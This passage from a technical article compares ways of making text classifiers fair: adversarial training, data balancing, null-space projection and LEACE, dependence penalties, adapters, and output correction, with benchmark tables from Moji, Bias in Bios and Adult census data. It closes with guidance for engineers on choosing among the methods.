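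Better labels would address this more directly. Xia and colleagues consider relabelling whole datasets too slow and expensive, and warn that a classifier might exaggerate a link between dialect and abuse even if every label were correct. Relabelling only a test set is much cheaper. If annotators who knew the dialect identified 1,000 harmless AAE tweets, the standard error of the false positive rate would be about 1.5 points instead of seven, and engineers could see whether the adversary had made the classifier flag fewer harmless tweets.

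## How does it compare with other ways of making a text classifier fair?

On the two standard text datasets, balancing the training data makes a classifier about as fair as adversarial training does, and is much simpler. Newer methods have outperformed adversarial training in particular tests, but none leads on every dataset. Adversarial training has one practical advantage over balancing: it can work when only some of the training texts are labeled with the protected attribute, or when those labels come from different texts altogether.

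### Changing what the classifier trains on

The simplest alternative is to remove the skew from the training data. Moji's training set has 40,000 happy and 10,000 sad tweets in African American English (AAE), and the reverse in Standard American English (SAE). An engineer can discard tweets at random until each of the four combinations of dialect and sentiment has 10,000, or keep them all and multiply the loss on the rarer combinations by four. Either way, relying on dialect no longer lowers the training loss. Discarding leaves only 40,000 of the 100,000 tweets for training.

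The effect of balancing depends on what the engineer balances. The fairlib toolkit from Shen and colleagues can equalise the groups overall, within each class, or across all combinations of group and class. Equalising them overall would not change the Moji dataset, because each dialect already accounts for half its tweets.

During training, FairBatch compares the groups' losses within each class and draws more examples from the group with the higher loss. If the loss on happy tweets is 0.4 in AAE and 0.7 in SAE, later batches contain more happy SAE tweets. This can help when one group's texts are harder to classify, a problem that equal numbers of examples alone would not fix. But equal losses do not guarantee equal true positive rates, because the loss also depends on how confident each prediction is.

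Resampling and reweighting need a protected label for every text they adjust. But Han and colleagues' adversary did about as well on Moji with a tenth of the protected labels.

### Deleting the attribute from a finished representation

Null-space projection (INLP) starts after the encoder has finished training. It trains a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from h, then removes the direction w that this classifier uses:

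h′ = h − (w·h / |w|²) w

If h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then w·h = 4 and |w|² = 2, so h′ = (1, −1). Since w·h′ is 0 for every text, that classifier can no longer separate the groups. Another linear classifier may still predict the attribute from the rest of h, so the procedure repeats. Each round can also delete information the task needs, which is Kumar, Tan and Sharma's main objection to this kind of removal.

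LEACE replaces the repeated training with a single formula that makes the average of h the same in every group while changing h as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. With two groups, this removes only one direction from h. Once the averages are equal, no linear attacker can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than one that ignores h. The groups can still differ in other ways, such as how widely their values spread, so a nonlinear attacker may still succeed.

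A related method, SAL, calculates how each direction in h varies with the protected label and deletes the directions with the strongest relationship. Shao and colleagues adapted it into H-SAL, which uses the self-descriptions mentioned earlier in place of protected labels:

1. Encode each text as x and its author's self-description as d.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix Ω, which is the average of xdᵀ over all the texts.
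3. Find the k directions in x that vary most strongly with the self-descriptions, using a standard matrix decomposition of Ω.
4. Delete those directions from every x and train a new task classifier on what remains.

They tested this on four Stack Exchange communities, where the task was to predict whether users had found an answer helpful. The representations came from BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and no author appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the three models, with accuracy first and the TPR gap in points second:

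| Attribute and community | No erasure | SAL, with protected labels | H-SAL, with self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 67.4%, 11.5 | 66.8%, 3.4 | 65.1%, 2.0 |
| Country, English | 59.3%, 10.1 | 59.5%, 9.8 | 57.8%, 9.4 |
| Engagement, English | 63.6%, 9.6 | 62.2%, 3.6 | 61.7%, 6.5 |

Across five attributes and four communities, H-SAL had a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of 20 comparisons and tied in two, but it was less accurate in all 20. H-SAL deleted 50 directions, while SAL deleted only as many as the protected label required, so the results don't show that self-descriptions are better than labels for choosing which directions to delete. Deleting 50 random directions changed little, which shows that H-SAL's directions were relevant. Shao and colleagues did not compare either method with adversarial training.

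### Penalising dependence directly

A training program can also measure how much the classifier's output depends on the protected attribute, and add that measure D to the loss:

L_Y + λD

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, sort the choices for D into three families. Some compare the groups' predictions, some compare their representations, and others measure the dependence between predictions and group labels, for example through mutual information. Their own choice compares the distributions of predictions in the two groups, p and q:

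D = −log [ (Σpq)² / (Σp² × Σq²) ]

D is 0 when the distributions match. In the earlier example, 50% of group A and 32% of group B receive positive predictions. Then Σpq = 0.5, Σp² = 0.5 and Σq² ≈ 0.565, which gives D ≈ 0.12. Training uses predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions, so the program estimates these sums by comparing pairs of texts in a batch.

A penalty like this doesn't need a second network that keeps up with the encoder, but it can fail in other ways. Liu, Chen and colleagues had to choose how close two predictions must be to count as similar. When they made this range too narrow on the Adult census data, accuracy fell to 24.8%, about what a classifier would score by calling everyone a high earner. The gaps between men and women were very small, as they are whenever a classifier gives everyone the same prediction.

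Leteno and colleagues apply their penalty to representations. They freeze the attribute-predicting network described earlier, then train the classifier to minimise its task loss plus β times the Wasserstein distance between two sets of pairs. Each pair in the first set contains the classifier's and the frozen network's representations of the same text. In the second set, the two representations come from randomly matched texts. If the classifier's representation is independent of the frozen network's, the two sets have the same distribution.

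The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the two representations are each a single 0 or 1, and they always agree. Half the true pairs are then (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), while random matching puts a quarter of the pairs in each of the four combinations. Moving half the pairs by a distance of 1 makes the distributions equal, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5.

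Leteno and colleagues estimate this distance with a second network, the critic, which learns to give true pairs higher scores than random ones. The classifier learns to shrink the difference between those scores, so the method is still adversarial. The researchers chose a critic because the discriminators in generative adversarial networks are unstable to train, and they limit the critic's weights to keep its scores from changing too abruptly.

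### Adapters that an engineer can switch off

Adversarial training normally changes the encoder permanently, but adapters make the change reversible. An adapter is a pair of small layers added to each layer of a frozen network, and training updates only these small layers. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses adapters that reduce 768 numbers to 96 and expand them back to 768, which takes about 148,000 parameters per layer.

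Tang and colleagues describe two earlier systems of this kind. DAM trains separate debiasing adapters alongside the task adapter, so an engineer can include or leave out the one for gender, for example. ConGater has gates that an engineer can adjust after training to change the balance between accuracy and fairness. Both use adversaries to train the debiasing parts.

FairNVT uses noise instead of an adversary. One adapter learns the task and another learns the protected attribute. The system adds random noise to the second adapter's output, joins the two outputs, and trains the task head with a penalty on the demographic parity gap. The noise offers limited privacy. In a test on face photographs, an attacker identified gender 52.1% of the time from a single noisy representation, but 92.5% of the time after averaging the noisy part over 50 draws. The same input can also receive different decisions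 because the system adds new noise each time.

### The fairlib comparison

In 2022, Shen and colleagues compared eight methods on Moji and Bias in Bios using the same code. They chose each method's settings by DTO, its distance from perfect accuracy and fairness. Fairness is again based on the TPR gap. All scores are percentages averaged over five runs, except for null-space projection, which they ran once:

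| Method | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Biographies accuracy | Biographies fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 61.2 | 82.3 | 85.1 |
| Balancing | 75.4 | 87.8 | 83.8 | 90.5 |
| One adversary | 75.6 | 89.3 | 81.7 | 90.7 |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.6 | 90.4 | 81.9 | 90.6 |
| Diverse adversaries that see the true label | 75.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 89.0 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 | 90.6 | 82.2 | 89.5 |
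| Equalising losses within each class | 75.3 | 89.2 | 81.8 | 88.9 |
| Contrastive training | 75.7 | 87.8 | 82.1 | 84.3 |
| Null-space projection | 73.3 | 85.6 | 82.3 | 88.6 |

On Moji, one adversary was 1.6 points fairer than balancing, a difference of about five standard errors, and equally accurate within the margin of error. On the biographies, the two were equally fair within the margin of error, but balancing was 2.2 points more accurate. It was also the only method that clearly improved both accuracy and fairness there.

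Moji is an easy case for balancing, because its test set lacks the training set's artificial skew. The biographies have no such mismatch between training and test sets, so they are better evidence about balancing. It is unclear why balancing raised accuracy on the biographies. If gender helps to predict profession in the test set, discouraging the classifier from using it should, if anything, have lowered accuracy.

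The toolkit's versions of the ordinary and diverse adversaries, FairBatch and null-space projection all did better than their original papers reported. Shen and colleagues credit this to more careful tuning and model selection. A new method can therefore appear to beat an adversary simply because its developers spent more time tuning their own method.

### Newer results on text

In Leteno and colleagues' comparison, how well their method does against adversarial training depends on which baseline is used. With a frozen encoder, their classifier reached 75.2% accuracy and 91.4% fairness on Moji. They list two sets of results for adversarial training, mostly copied from earlier papers. Their method looks far better than the weaker baseline, which has 74.5% accuracy and 81.5% fairness. It looks nearly equal to the stronger one, which has 75.6% and 90.4%, the same as Shen and colleagues' figures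 for diverse adversaries. On the biographies, their method reached 82.4% accuracy and 89.0% fairness, compared with 81.1% and 87.3% for the weaker baseline and 81.9% and 90.6% for the stronger one.

The new method has a clearer advantage when protected labels are scarce. Leteno and colleagues normally trained the frozen network on gender labels for 1% of the biographies. When they instead trained it on 8,640 artificial sentences from another dataset, fairness was almost unchanged, at 88.9%. However, both sources contain obvious gendered words. With a third source from which the researchers had removed such words, fairness fell to 86.8%, not far above the 85.1% of ordinary training. Training the network to represent both datasets similarly raised it to 88.7%. They did not test using another dataset's labels for dialect, which has fewer unmistakable cues.

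They also found that hiding more information within one method did not make its decisions fairer on the biographies. Raising β from 1 to 100 lowered an attacker's accuracy from 96.7% to 77.7%, but fairness fell from 89.0% to 87.9%. This supports the earlier conclusion, from comparisons between methods, that leakage is a poor guide to how fair a classifier's decisions are.

Tang and colleagues compared FairNVT with several methods on Bias in Bios, using BERT and three runs each. They measured the gap in demographic parity instead of true positive rates:

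| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 ± 0.2% | 2.0 ± 0.2 |
| FairNVT | 80.6 ± 0.4% | 1.6 ± 0.1 |
| Null-space projection | 76.4 ± 0.1% | 1.7 ± 0.1 |
| ConGater | 82.4 ± 0.5% | 1.9 ± 0.3 |
| SUP, another projection method | 77.2 ± 0.2% | 2.1 ± 0.5 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 76.8 ± 2.4% | 2.1 ± 0.2 |
| DAM | 80.3 ± 0.4% | 2.2 ± 0.5 |

Adversarial fine-tuning had by far the largest variation in accuracy, which fits its reputation for instability. The adapter methods were more accurate and more consistent. But the table provides little evidence about fairness, because all the gaps are within 0.6 points of each other and the classifier without any debiasing already has a gap of 2.0. That classifier is also about ten points less accurate than Shen and colleagues' equivalent, so the large gains in accuracy may come from better training in general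 and have little to do with debiasing.

### A poor result on census data

Liu, Chen and colleagues report a much worse result for adversarial training, though on tables of census data rather than text. They predicted high income on Adult with gender as the protected attribute:

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap, in points | TPR gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6 ± 0.3% | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
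| Adversary | 81.6 ± 1.3% | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Penalty on the parity gap | 82.4 ± 0.4% | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.0 ± 0.5% | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |
| Correcting finished predictions | 80.3 ± 0.8% | 5.8 ± 1.7 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |

The adversary lowered accuracy by four points and did not change the average parity gap. This looks more like failed training than a limit of the method, since Zhang and colleagues nearly equalised both error rates on the same dataset while losing only 1.5 points. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried ten weights between 0.5 and 3.5, so a lower weight or a gradual schedule might have worked. Still, an engineer could easily run into the same failure, whereas the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty gave consistent results over ten runs.

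The simple parity penalty almost closed the parity gap but more than doubled the TPR gap, from 8.4 points with no intervention to 20.2. No intervention would therefore have been better for an engineer who wanted equal opportunity, which the TPR gap measures.

### Classifiers built on large language models

There are several ways to turn a large language model into a classifier, and they allow different kinds of debiasing. The cheapest to train is a small network on top of the model's fixed representations, or embeddings. Leteno and colleagues tested this on Bias in Bios with embeddings from SFR-Embedding-2_R, which its developers built on the language model Mistral-7B. Leakage is again an attacker's accuracy in predicting gender:

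| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 86.1% | 97.9% |
| Adversarial training | 84.8% | 90.3% | 89.1% |
| Adversarial training and balancing | 84.3% | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| Wasserstein penalty | 85.2% | 90.0% | 97.8% |
| Gate and balancing | 84.4% | 92.7% | 99.9% |

Adversarial training did well here, with fairness 4.2 points higher than ordinary training and accuracy 0.7 points lower. The fairest method combined balancing with Gate, which gives the classifier the protected attribute as an input. Gate without balancing reached only 83.5% fairness, so much of the combined method's fairness probably came from balancing. Leteno and colleagues did not test balancing alone on these embeddings, although it would have been the most informative baseline.

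In this test, the adversary could change only the small network on top. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) warns that methods which alter the training objective are expensive for large models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces that cost. It freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BAᵀ

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, matrices A and B with eight columns each have 65,536 parameters in total, or 0.4% of the original 16.8 million.

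*Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) combines LoRA with gradient reversal. A developer holds the task labels, and a compliance officer holds protected labels for different examples. They take turns training and exchange only their corrections, so neither sees the other's data. Because nobody has both labels for the same example, they can't balance the combinations of task label and group.

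Adversarial training improved demographic parity and false positive rates in some cases, but a penalty that kept the two parties' corrections orthogonal reduced bias more consistently. These results come from photographs of faces and a vision network with 86 million parameters, so they may not carry over to text or to much larger models. The closest evidence for language models is Liu, Qu and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, described earlier, in which the benefit of adversarial training disappeared after further training. However, that model wrote hospital summaries and did not classify texts.

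Many organisations now skip training and prompt a language model for a label instead. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) found that adding an instruction to be fair had little or no effect on group fairness. The paper's explanation is that fairness concerns the distribution of decisions, and a model that judges one text at a time has no information about how often it has approved each group. It also found that changing the training objective gave the most reliable trade-off for classifiers built on embeddings, while correcting the outputs was promising for prompted models.

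Two other methods need access only to the model's outputs:

- *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) changes the protected attribute in the input and corrects the decision if the answers show unfair treatment. On a task of predicting whether people would reoffend, this improved Llama 3's fairness between racial groups by up to 27 percentage points. The "adversaries" here are altered sentences, and no second network takes part. The method suits an attribute that the text states outright, such as "Black" or "white", better than dialect, which can affect every word.
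- Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, combine the outputs of closed-source safety classifiers in a new model. They report that it treats texts about different identity groups more consistently, with minimal effect on performance.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access it requires | Protected labels for training | Main target | Cost and stability |
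|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Encoder, or layers on top of it | A small share can be enough, even from other texts | Parity or equalized odds, depending on its data and inputs | Cheap per step, but needs many tuning runs and can collapse |
| Balancing | Training data | Every text used | Equal error rates, if balanced within each class | One ordinary training run; stable |
| FairBatch | Training data and training program | Every text used | Equal losses within each class | Slightly more than ordinary training |
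| INLP or LEACE | Finished representation | Enough texts to estimate the directions | Hiding linear information, with no direct control over decisions | Cheap; LEACE needs only one calculation |
| Dependence penalty | Training program | Enough from each group in every batch | Whichever gap the penalty measures | Usually more stable than an adversary, but sensitive to its settings |
| Adversarial adapters | Internal layers of the network | As for an adversary | As for an adversary | Few parameters to train; reversible |
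| Correcting predictions | Outputs only | A labelled sample, and often the person's group at decision time | Parity or equalized odds | Very cheap, but may treat identical texts differently |

An engineer who has protected labels for the whole training set and wants equal error rates should try balancing first. An adversary is worth adding only if it improves fairness further at similar accuracy. The two methods can be combined: on the Mistral-based embeddings, adding balancing to an adversary raised fairness by 1.1 points and lowered accuracy by 0.5.

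An adversary is easier to justify when only a small share of the texts have protected labels, or when the labels belong to a separate collection. Leteno and colleagues' penalty also suits this situation, and MABR needs no protected labels in training at all. If the goal is demographic parity, a penalty on the parity gap is more direct than balancing or an adversary, but the engineer still needs to check the error rates.

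When the encoder is fixed, an engineer can still train an adversary on the layers above it, or use LEACE if they don't have the resources for tuning. If they only have access to the classifier's outputs, they can only correct its predictions, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group. A company can't do this for anonymous tweets unless it first guesses which group each author belongs to.
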